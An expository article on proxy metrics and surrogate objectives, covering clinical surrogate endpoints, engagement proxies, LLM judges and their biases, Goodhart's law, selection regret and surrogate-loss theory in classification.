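# Proxy Metrics and Surrogate Objectives: When Agreement with an Oracle Justifies a Decision

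## Proxies, oracles and the decisions made with them

A proxy is a measurement that people use because the thing they care about takes too long or costs too much to measure. Doctors watch blood pressure because strokes may take years to happen. Lenders look at credit scores because they have to decide whether to make a loan before they can see whether it is repaid. Medical researchers call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint, and online businesses call it a proxy metric. Chemists and engineers use surrogate models, which predict how a design would perform so that nobody has to build it first.

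People usually compare a proxy with a better measurement on a sample of cases, and if the two agree well, they rely on the proxy alone. Whether that is sound depends on what they use the proxy to decide. A score that describes a thousand cases well in aggregate may not help in picking the best of four.

The true objective is what the decision-maker cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is a cheaper or faster score that stands in for it. The oracle is the reference evaluation that people check the proxy against, such as a laboratory experiment, a human label or a stronger AI model. The oracle is not the true objective, and it can be wrong.

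### A blood marker, a week of clicks and an AI judge

In cancer trials the objective is usually a longer life, and the oracle is overall survival, the time from the start of treatment to death from any cause. Survival can take years to observe, so doctors also follow proteins in the blood (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026, *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*). A falling level of alpha-fetoprotein, for instance, suggests that a liver tumour is responding to treatment. But many patients with liver cancer never have a raised level, so doctors have nothing to compare later readings with. Doctors track another protein, carcinoembryonic antigen, when bowel cancer has spread to the liver, but Gonzalez and colleagues find that it has only a limited correlation with survival.

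Other markers have much more evidence behind them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, accepts LDL cholesterol for cholesterol-lowering drugs and the amount of viral RNA in the blood for HIV drugs, according to its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that a surrogate endpoint replaces direct measurement of whether patients feel better, function better or live longer, and reports that 45 per cent of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on one. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a 2026 review of prostate cancer drugs, cites an analysis of cancer approvals based on surrogates, in which only 14 per cent were later shown to lengthen survival. The rest may still prolong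 life, since a follow-up study can be too small or too short to detect a gain.

An online business faces a similar wait. A video service might change its recommendations and want to know whether more subscribers will still be there in a year. It runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, and counts clicks in the first week. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calls the outcome that directly measures business success, such as retention, the north-star metric. Small effects also make retention hard to use. Experimenters at a subscription service often see who has stayed by the end of a test, as Chou notes from work at Netflix, but most product changes affect retention so little that only a very large experiment can detect the difference.

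Clicks can be associated with either more or less later activity, depending on how they are normalised. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. They looked for behaviour that preceded a move to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4 per cent of these users made. More clicks went with more later activity when the researchers expressed a day's clicks as a percentile of the user's own history, but with less when they divided clicks by the number of items shown and subtracted the user's recent typical rate. Wang and colleagues think that raw clicks largely reflect broad, shallow browsing. Saving an item went with more later activity under both methods. These results are associations in usage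 logs, and two weeks of activity is itself a proxy for a year of retention.

The third proxy, the AI judge, is newer. It is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, that a developer prompts to grade another model's answers. The objective might be that the answer helps the person who asked, and the oracle might be an expert's grade. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe a failure in which a team compares two versions of a system and releases version A because the judge scored it higher, but users hate it. This usually happens because AI judges tend to give long, elaborate answers higher scores whatever their quality.

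Whether a model is a judge or an oracle depends on how it is used. Landesberg and Narayan used an August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 as the oracle in their benchmark. Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested the same version as a judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a production search system, treats AI judges as measuring instruments and holds that a validation applies only to the full combination of model version, prompt, grading rubric, scale, sampling settings and pass threshold. On that view, a team that rewrites the prompt needs to validate the judge again.

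### Four uses of a proxy

A proxy has to get different things right for different uses. The uses below are ordered from least to most optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a search or training process pushes up the proxy score.

**Reporting an average level.** A company reports that its assistant's answers have an average quality of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody uses the score to choose anything, so it is under no optimization pressure, but the scale has to be right. A judge that adds 0.2 to every true score ranks answers exactly as the oracle does, but every average it produces is 0.2 too high. *Dear Algo* notes that agreement does not calibrate a numeric score, so it reports one of its results as "judge-qualified yield" rather than as precision by human standards.

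Clinical trials and A/B tests compare two averages. The constant error of 0.2 does no harm here because it drops out of the difference, but an error that differs between the two sides can reverse the ranking. Suppose version B's answers are worth 0.70 on average and version A's 0.65, but the judge adds 0.10 to A's score because its answers are longer. A then wins by 0.75 to 0.70. For this reason, Landesberg and Narayan set one requirement for levels and another for rankings.

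Some medical treatments have produced a large gain on a proxy without a visible gain in survival. Gonzalez and colleagues describe PREMIERE, a 2016 trial that compared radioactive beads with chemotherapy, both delivered through the blood supply of liver tumours. The median time to tumour progression was 26 months with the beads and 6.8 months with chemotherapy, but patients given the beads did not live longer. The trial was small, took place at a single centre and had survival only as a secondary outcome, so it could have missed a real benefit. Still, its results do not support inferring longer life from slower progression.

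**Choosing one candidate from a pool.** Many AI systems draw several answers to one prompt and keep the one that the judge scores highest, a method with the name best-of-n. Laboratories do much the same when a model ranks thousands of possible catalysts and chemists make the top one. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, supply a vocabulary for both. The pool is the set of candidates on offer. The champion is the candidate with the highest proxy score. Regret is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the one chosen:

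$$\text{regret} = \max_{x \in \text{pool}} f(x) - f(\text{champion}),$$

where *f* is true value. Without oracle evaluations nobody can see regret. A team that looks only at proxy scores sees a champion with an excellent score.

Pressure grows with the size of the pool, because every extra candidate is another chance for a badly overrated one to rank first. Good average accuracy offers little protection because, as Ma and Zhao observe, a search uses its model at the top of the model's own ranking, where overrated candidates collect.

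**Training or searching against the proxy.** Instead of choosing from a fixed pool, a process keeps producing new candidates and moves towards whatever scores well. For example, developers train a policy, such as a language model, on the scores of a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences to grade answers. After studying user behaviour, Wang and colleagues built signals such as saves and sustained exploration into the training of Pinterest's ranking models, and A/B tests then showed gains in engagement and in measures related to retention. They also warn that a fixed surrogate becomes outdated as users' interests change.

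Ma and Zhao draw a similar boundary between selection from a fixed menu and open-ended search, in which a designer can easily generate unlimited candidates until one meets a quality threshold. They note that some searches now go further and feed the model's predictions back in as if they were measurements. Evidence about a single choice does not carry over to such a loop. Landesberg's study of best-of-n covers one round of selection with a fixed judge and excludes repeated optimisation, because a check made at the start covers only the answers that the policy gave then, and training changes the answers.

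### Correlation and a choice among four answers

The figure people most often quote for a proxy is its correlation with the oracle, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. For proxy scores *S* and oracle scores *O*, it is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

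Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation. Kendall's version, in its simplest form, takes the number of pairs of candidates that the proxy and oracle put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A tied pair adds nothing to either count.

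Landesberg gives a small example of what these figures can hide. Four answers to one prompt have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a perfect choice gives 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to pick at random, and the expected quality is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4, or about 0.74. The average regret is about 0.16, which is most of the 0.22 gap between the best answer and the worst.

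Two more judges rank the four answers. The first puts the best answer first and the remaining three in reverse order. The second orders those three correctly but puts the best answer last.

| Judge's order, by true quality | Kendall's rank correlation | True quality of the choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tied | 0 | 0.74 on average | 0.16 on average |
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
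| 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Rank correlation weights all six pairs equally, but the choice depends only on which answer ranks first. The correlation of zero would be a more useful summary for a decision that used the whole ranking.

Ordinary correlation can mislead in the other direction once a sample covers several prompts. Suppose the sample also includes a harder prompt, whose four answers have true quality 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and the judge gives 0.8 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one. Across the eight answers, the correlation between judge and truth is about 0.96, yet using the judge to choose an answer to either prompt is no better than choosing at random. The correlation reflects a real difference in how good the answers to each prompt tend to be, so someone who wanted to compare the two prompts could use the judge's scores.

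### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The best-known warning about proxies comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms held, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the estimates, published in 1970, looked quite stable. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, because if the relationship held, changing interest rates would be enough to restrain the money supply.

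The controls ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

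Goodhart turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it for the purpose of control. The looser modern form is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

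Goodhart's law offers limited guidance on particular decisions. "Will tend to" gives no rate or threshold, and some proxies remain reliable after they become targets. Many trials, with several kinds of drug, have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so the FDA accepts blood pressure as a substitute for strokes when a company tests a new drug. Doctors treat blood pressure as a target, and it still predicts stroke risk. Anyone using a proxy therefore needs to know what agreement with the oracle a particular decision requires and where to measure it.

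The FDA warns drug developers not to assume that a surrogate endpoint accepted in one clinical setting will suit another, because acceptance depends on the disease, the patients, the way the drug works and the treatments already available. Ma and Zhao take a similar position on models that stand in for experiments. They hold that trust in a model applies only to a particular task and deployment, and that it lapses when someone retrains the model or the candidates change.

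## What a proxy must get right for each kind of decision

The table gives the requirement for each of the four uses, and the errors that each use can tolerate.

| Use | What the proxy must get right | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a level | The average, without bias | Random errors on single items |
| Comparing two averages | The sign of the difference | Random errors, and a bias that both sides share |
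| Choosing from a pool | The order of candidates whose true values clearly differ | Any distortion of the scale that keeps the order |
| Optimising | The order among the candidates that the search reaches | Errors on candidates that it never reaches |

### Noise averages out and bias does not

The bias of a proxy is the error that remains on average over many items. Noise is the rest, which scatters around zero. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per answer, and a team scores 10,000 answers from each of two systems. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, meaning its typical distance from the value it would settle at with unlimited data, is

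$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.5^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.007.$$

If one system's answers are truly better by 0.02 on average, this judge ranks the two systems correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. For a single pair of answers that differ by 0.02, it would pick the better one only about 51 per cent of the time.

A bias of 0.02 towards one system stays at 0.02 however many answers the team scores. If system B is truly better by 0.01 but the judge's bias adds 0.02 to A's score, A appears better by 0.01. The team then wrongly picks A 56 per cent of the time with 100 answers per system, 92 per cent with 10,000, and practically always with a million. Noise also stops averaging out if the errors are not independent, for example if most of the prompts concern one subject that the judge often scores wrongly.

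A constant error drops out of a comparison, and some errors that are not constant also leave the order intact. Suppose a judge that marks answers as pass or fail passes 90 per cent of the good ones and, wrongly, 20 per cent of the bad ones. If a share *p* of a system's answers is good, the reported pass rate is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

A judge gives a pass rate of 41 per cent to a system with 30 per cent good answers, and 83 per cent to one with 90 per cent. Both pass rates are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb. But the better system still gets the higher pass rate. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares a judge with a consistent bias to a very strict teacher, who marks all students down but may still rank them correctly.

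A comparison of two systems can fail when the judge's error rates differ between them, for example if one system's bad answers are unusually fluent and the judge passes more of them. Prentice's criterion, a condition for surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, rules out this failure by requiring the same relation between surrogate and outcome in both arms.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared AI judges with human votes on single answers and on whole systems. Five models judged 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on single battles, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap in the votes, Han and Kim then drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and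 100 battles. The last column below counts the pairs for which at least 95 per cent of the samples at one of these sizes favoured the same system as the full set of votes.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa on single battles | Pairs decided as the voters did, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 15 |
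| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 7 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts for each of their 22 pairs, while eight of the 23 pairs took at least 50 human votes. So a judge can be unreliable on single answers and still compare systems well.

Luna's main problem was bias towards Anthropic's models. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, it scored them 0.245 higher than the voters did, and the voters had put them in the last three places out of nine. Flash-Lite and Haiku also had biases of 0.1 or more, but theirs favoured Google's and OpenAI's models, which the voters also liked best, so those biases would mostly have widened the real gaps. A bias reverses a comparison only if it favours the worse model by more than the true difference. Users may not have preferred the correct answers, and Luna might do better with other settings, since it ran with its reasoning turned off.

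Using a different judge may reveal a bias that repeating the measurement with the same judge does not. When Han and Kim had Flash-Lite judge about 500 battles three times, its verdict on each battle was the same every time. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that five judges produced three different winners on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, although on another benchmark four of the five ranked the models identically.

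Experimenters can turn some biases into noise. If a judge tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, showing each system first half the time gives both the same advantage. The strength of this preference can depend on the material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. For three of them, the rate was at least 2.4 times as high on a harder benchmark.

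### The order that selection needs

Averaging doesn't help someone choose among four answers to one prompt, because each answer has only its own score. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be enough to compare models across many prompts, but looks for correlation within each prompt when a judge has to pick an answer.

Ma and Zhao state exactly what selection requires. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of candidate *x*, $\hat f(x)$ its proxy score, and $\varepsilon \ge 0$ the largest regret that the decision-maker will accept. Regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every possible pool if and only if, for every two candidates *x* and *y*,

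$$f(x) - f(y) > \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat f(x) > \hat f(y).$$

The proxy must never rank a candidate above one whose true value is more than $\varepsilon$ higher. It must not tie them either, because the tie-break might pick the worse one.

To prove this, suppose the condition holds and take any pool. Let *b* be its best candidate and *c* the champion. If *b* were better than *c* by more than $\varepsilon$, *b* would have the higher proxy score by the condition, and *c* would not be the champion. So the regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

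Now suppose the condition fails. Then some candidate *x* is better than another candidate *y* by more than $\varepsilon$, but *y* scores at least as high. If the pool contains only these two, *y* can win with regret greater than $\varepsilon$, so a single such pair is enough to break the guarantee.

The condition does not restrict the order of candidates that are nearly equal. The judge that ranked four answers worth 0.90, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70 in that order had a rank correlation of zero with the truth, yet it satisfies the condition for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Without the best answer, the judge picks the one worth 0.68 instead of the one worth 0.70, so the regret is 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the proxy must correctly order every pair of candidates with unequal values.

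A guarantee for every pool is a strong requirement. For a single pool, the champion only has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate, however badly the proxy orders the others. But people usually choose a proxy before they know which candidates will be in the pool.

### Accurate proxies that choose badly

Scientists often judge a predictive model by its $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \bar f\big)^2},$$

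where $\bar f$ is the average true value. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse than that.

Suppose 10,000 candidates have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a proxy scores every candidate exactly except the worst, which it scores 1.1 instead of 0. The only squared error is $1.1^2 = 1.21$, and the squared deviations from the average add up to about 833.5, so $R^2 = 1 - 1.21/833.5$, or about 0.9985. Yet choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score selects the worst one, for a regret of 1. If the pool were instead ten candidates drawn at random from the same 10,000, the same proxy, with the same $R^2$, would be very good, because the overrated candidate would be in the pool only once in a thousand draws.

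Accuracy is not necessary either. A proxy equal to 1,000 times the true value has an $R^2$ of about minus four million, yet it chooses the best candidate from every pool. Its correlation with the true value is a perfect 1, because multiplying by a constant keeps the points on a straight line. But if the proxy is the true value raised to the hundredth power, the correlation drops to about 0.24, even though it still chooses the best candidate every time.

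Two proxies can have the same mean squared error and lead to opposite selections. Ma and Zhao prove this with a pool in which one candidate is good and the rest are worthless. Suppose there are 100 candidates, the good one worth 1 and the others 0. Proxy A is off by 0.2 on every candidate, in either direction, so the good one scores at least 0.8, the others score at most 0.2, and the top score belongs to the good one. Proxy B is exact on 99 candidates but gives one worthless candidate a score of 2, so the top score belongs to a worthless one. Both proxies have a mean squared error of 0.04.

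These cases are artificial. In practice, a more accurate model will often choose better, but how often has to be measured. Ma and Zhao fitted 432 models to design problems in which they knew the true value of every candidate. In one of six conditions, where the training data were biased, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and regret was only 0.33.

### When a search leaves the tested candidates

The ordinal criterion applies to a fixed set of candidates, but optimisation can produce candidates outside that set. Suppose an answer of $L$ words has true quality $L(600-L)/90{,}000$, which peaks at 1 for 300 words, and the proxy is the word count. The proxy correctly orders every pair of answers up to 300 words long. But training that rewards length keeps lengthening answers past 300 words, and quality falls to 0.56 at 500 words and zero at 600.

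Ma and Zhao quantify how quickly a guarantee weakens when the candidates change. Suppose an audit, a planned set of oracle evaluations, has shown that a proxy's choice fails in at most a share $\rho$ of pools, each with *N* candidates from one distribution. If that distribution then shifts by a total variation distance of $\beta$ (the largest change in the probability of any event), the guaranteed limit on failures rises to $\rho + N\beta$. With pools of 100 and an initial limit of 5 per cent, a shift of 0.001 raises the limit to 15 per cent. A shift of 0.01 raises it above 100 per cent, so the audit no longer guarantees anything, although the proxy might still work well.

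### A substitute that provably works

In machine learning, people routinely optimise a substitute for the true objective, and mathematicians have proved that one large family of substitutes leads to the right result. A classifier learns to sort cases into two groups, such as spam and ordinary mail, from examples labelled *Y* = +1 or −1. It gives each case *X* a score $g(X)$ and predicts the sign of the score. The true objective is a low error rate, $R(g) = P(\operatorname{sign} g(X) \ne Y)$.

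Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of classifier. A small change in the scores usually leaves the number of errors as it was, so an algorithm cannot tell which way to move. Algorithms therefore minimise the average of a surrogate loss $\phi(Y g(X))$, whose argument is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is

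$$\phi(m) = \max(0,\, 1 - m).$$

It is zero when the score is correct and has size 1 or more, and it grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a general bound. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any rule could reach, which is above zero if identical cases can have different labels. Let $R_\phi(g)$ be the average surrogate loss and $R_\phi^*$ its lowest possible value. Then for every classifier and every distribution of cases,

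$$\psi\big(R(g) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(g) - R_\phi^*,$$

where $\psi$ is a function that depends only on the loss. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta) = |\theta|$, so the excess error is never more than the excess hinge loss. A classifier within 0.02 of the lowest possible hinge loss is within two percentage points of the lowest possible error rate.

For the hinge loss, the argument takes only a few lines. Consider cases of one type, of which 70 per cent have the label +1. If the classifier gives them a score *a* between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is

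$$0.7(1-a) + 0.3(1+a) = 1 - 0.4a.$$

When 70 per cent of cases of a given type are labelled +1, the lowest expected hinge loss is 0.6, at $a = 1$. A score of zero or below, which predicts −1, gives an expected hinge loss of at least 1. The wrong prediction therefore adds at least 0.4 to the hinge loss, and it adds 0.4 to the error rate by raising it from 30 to 70 per cent. The minimum increase in hinge loss equals the increase in error rate for any other percentage too. Averaging over all types of case shows that a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by no more than its expected hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible hinge loss.

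Other losses give weaker guarantees. For the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which the AdaBoost algorithm uses, $\psi(\theta) = 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the excess error is below about 0.20. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that for all smooth losses of this kind, halving the bound on the excess error near the optimum requires reducing the excess surrogate loss to about a quarter of its value.

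Some plausible losses give no guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if predicting the less likely label always gives a higher expected surrogate loss than the lowest achievable. A convex loss meets this requirement if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for *m* up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above it is convex and always decreasing, but it fails because its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. The score that minimises the expected loss is then exactly zero for every type of case in which the share of positive labels is between a third and two thirds, so types with 40 and 60 per cent positive labels get the same score even though their more likely labels differ.

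The hinge loss does not satisfy the ordinal criterion, even though minimising it works. Suppose there are two equally common types of case, and the label is always +1. One classifier scores both types 0.1, so it makes no errors but has an average hinge loss of 0.9. Another scores them 1 and −0.1, so it gets half the cases wrong but has an average hinge loss of only 0.55. Someone choosing between the two by hinge loss would pick the worse one. The hinge loss is a loose bound on the error rate far from the minimum and a tight one close to it, so in this problem minimising it fully is safer than using it to choose between two mediocre candidates.

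### Limits on the class of models

The bound compares a classifier with the best rule of any kind, and real algorithms search a restricted class. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show how badly this can go with linear scores. Their construction, with particular numbers filled in, has four types of case on a line:

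| Position *x* | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

Let the score be $g(x) = wx$. (Adding a constant does not help, because the cases are symmetric.) Any positive slope *w* classifies the two large groups correctly and has an error rate of 10 per cent. But for slopes between −1 and 10 the average hinge loss is

$$0.9(1 - 0.1w) + 0.1(1 + w) = 1 + 0.01w,$$

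and outside that range it is higher than at the nearer end. The minimum is at $w = -1$, where the classifier gets 90 per cent of cases wrong. The few cases at the ends outweigh the many near the middle, because the same slope changes their scores ten times as much. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss has this problem. However small the error rate of the best linear rule, as long as it is above zero, there are data on which the surrogate's minimiser is wrong almost everywhere.

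A stronger assumption restores a guarantee. Suppose all cases lie within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear rule with a slope of at most *B* gives a correct score of at least 1 to all but a share $\nu$ of them. Then the hinge minimiser's error rate is at most $(B+1)\nu$. In the example, $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. If the misplaced cases at the ends made up only 1 per cent of all cases, the bound would be 11 per cent, and the minimiser would get only that 1 per cent wrong. No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by much more than a factor of two.

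Restrictions may also come from outside, such as from a law that requires a fair rule or a bank that wants one its staff can explain. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, distinguish limits on which cases may get a positive prediction from limits on the mathematical form of the score. If only the predictions are limited, minimising the hinge loss still gives the best permitted rule, and hinge losses are the only surrogates that guarantee this. In the four-point example, suppose the score may take any form between −1 and 1 as long as it changes sign once, at zero. The lowest hinge loss is then 0.1 for the good rule and 0.9 for the bad one, the same as their error rates.

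The exponential loss fails here because it weights cases differently from the error rate. A wrong prediction where one label is 90 per cent likely adds four times as much to the error rate as one where it is 60 per cent likely, but about twenty times as much to the exponential loss. This matters only when a constraint prevents the classifier from getting both kinds of case right, because minimising the exponential loss can then lead it to give up the kind that adds more to the error rate.

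Allowing any form of score can make minimisation hard, because the permitted scores no longer form a convex set. Kitagawa and colleagues avoid this problem for monotone rules, under which a prediction may not switch from positive to negative as a case's characteristics increase. An algorithm can find the best permitted rule by searching all non-decreasing scores between −1 and 1 with linear programming, a standard and fast method, but it may miss that rule if it searches only linear scores.

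Zhong develops bounds that account for the class of models. They include a term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can reach, minus the average loss if the best model in the class could be chosen separately for each case. For the hinge loss with linear scores in the four-point example, the gap is 0.99, so the bound allows the 90 per cent error rate. All of these results measure errors against the labels in the data, so if the labels are wrong, a classifier can come close to the lowest possible error rate and still make the wrong decisions.

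## Checking the oracle before measuring agreement with it

Measured agreement between a proxy and an oracle depends on the oracle's errors as well as the proxy's. Random errors in the oracle make a good proxy look worse than it is, and a bad proxy looks better than it is if it shares the oracle's errors. When a question has more than one right answer, the proxy and the oracle can disagree although neither is wrong.

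### Random errors lower the correlation

Suppose people could repeat a measurement on the same item endlessly and average the results. Call that average the item's settled value. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from differences between settled values:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the settled values and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. If the errors of the proxy *S* and the oracle *O* are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is

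$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_S\, \rho_O},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the settled values. This is the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Independent errors leave the covariance unchanged on average but increase both variances, so the correlation shrinks.

If an oracle has a reliability of 0.25, a noiseless proxy that matches its settled values exactly will correlate with it at $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. A team that required a correlation of 0.7 would reject every proxy with independent errors, however good. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to pedestrians, notes that researchers in its field rarely report the reliability of the human ratings they compare models with.

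The check is to label the same items more than once. With independent errors, the correlation between two sets of labels estimates the reliability of one set. Averaging *K* labels per item raises the reliability to

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

For the oracle with a reliability of 0.25, averaging four labels raises reliability to 0.57 and the highest possible correlation to 0.76. Averaging twelve labels raises them to 0.80 and 0.89, respectively.

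People often disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare pairs of chatbot answers and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their original preference had been slight. If we ignore ties and assume that each choice has the same independent chance of departing from a settled preference, 68 per cent agreement implies an error rate of 20 per cent, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A proxy that predicted every settled preference correctly would then match a single label only 80 per cent of the time. The researchers tested models only on the strong preferences, which are more consistent, so close choices remain untested.

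Some answers may not reflect any settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Inconsistent annotators can also err more in one direction than the other. In a set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

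Researchers can also invert the attenuation formula by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_S \rho_O}$, but the result can be badly wrong when an estimated reliability is close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores of how difficult training images are for a model, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images, using two training runs for each score. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation, in 70 of the classes, and in one it was about 24,000. Li and Ni therefore correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they use the reliabilities' upper confidence bounds in the divisor, which makes the correction smaller. In a simulation with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

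Noisy labels can also make a proxy look better than it is, if the standard is how well people agree with each other. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip always agrees with one of them. According to *Beyond correlation* (2024), items with such noisy labels account for much of AI judges' apparent success at matching people's answers. On items where people were nearly unanimous, they agreed with each other far more than the judges agreed with them. It is therefore worth reporting agreement separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they were split.

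### Consistent oracles that are wrong

An oracle can give the same wrong value every time, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the error. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 answers three times each. The model gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores of nine human raters. Those raters correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, so noise in their scores explains almost none of the model's disagreement with them.

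Repeating an oracle's judgements is more informative if something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, changes between repeats. In *Reliability without Validity*, the judge Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.99, but when it saw every pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would do so 50 per cent of the time. The human study in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order of the answers when annotators rated a pair again, and all the repeat ratings were within one point of the first on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical answers to catch careless raters.

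A rater who consistently misreads the question also passes these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". To detect this, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the instructions, or compare how groups of annotators respond to the same items.

### Errors that the proxy and the oracle share

Suppose an oracle's score is quality plus length, $O = Q + L$, where *Q* and *L* are independent and have the same variance $v$. The proxy is length alone. Its correlation with the oracle is

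$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,\, Q+L)}{\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{2v}} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2}\,v} \approx 0.71,$$

although the proxy contains no information about quality. A proxy that measured quality perfectly would have exactly the same correlation with this oracle. Repeated labelling doesn't help, because the oracle gives the same score every time.

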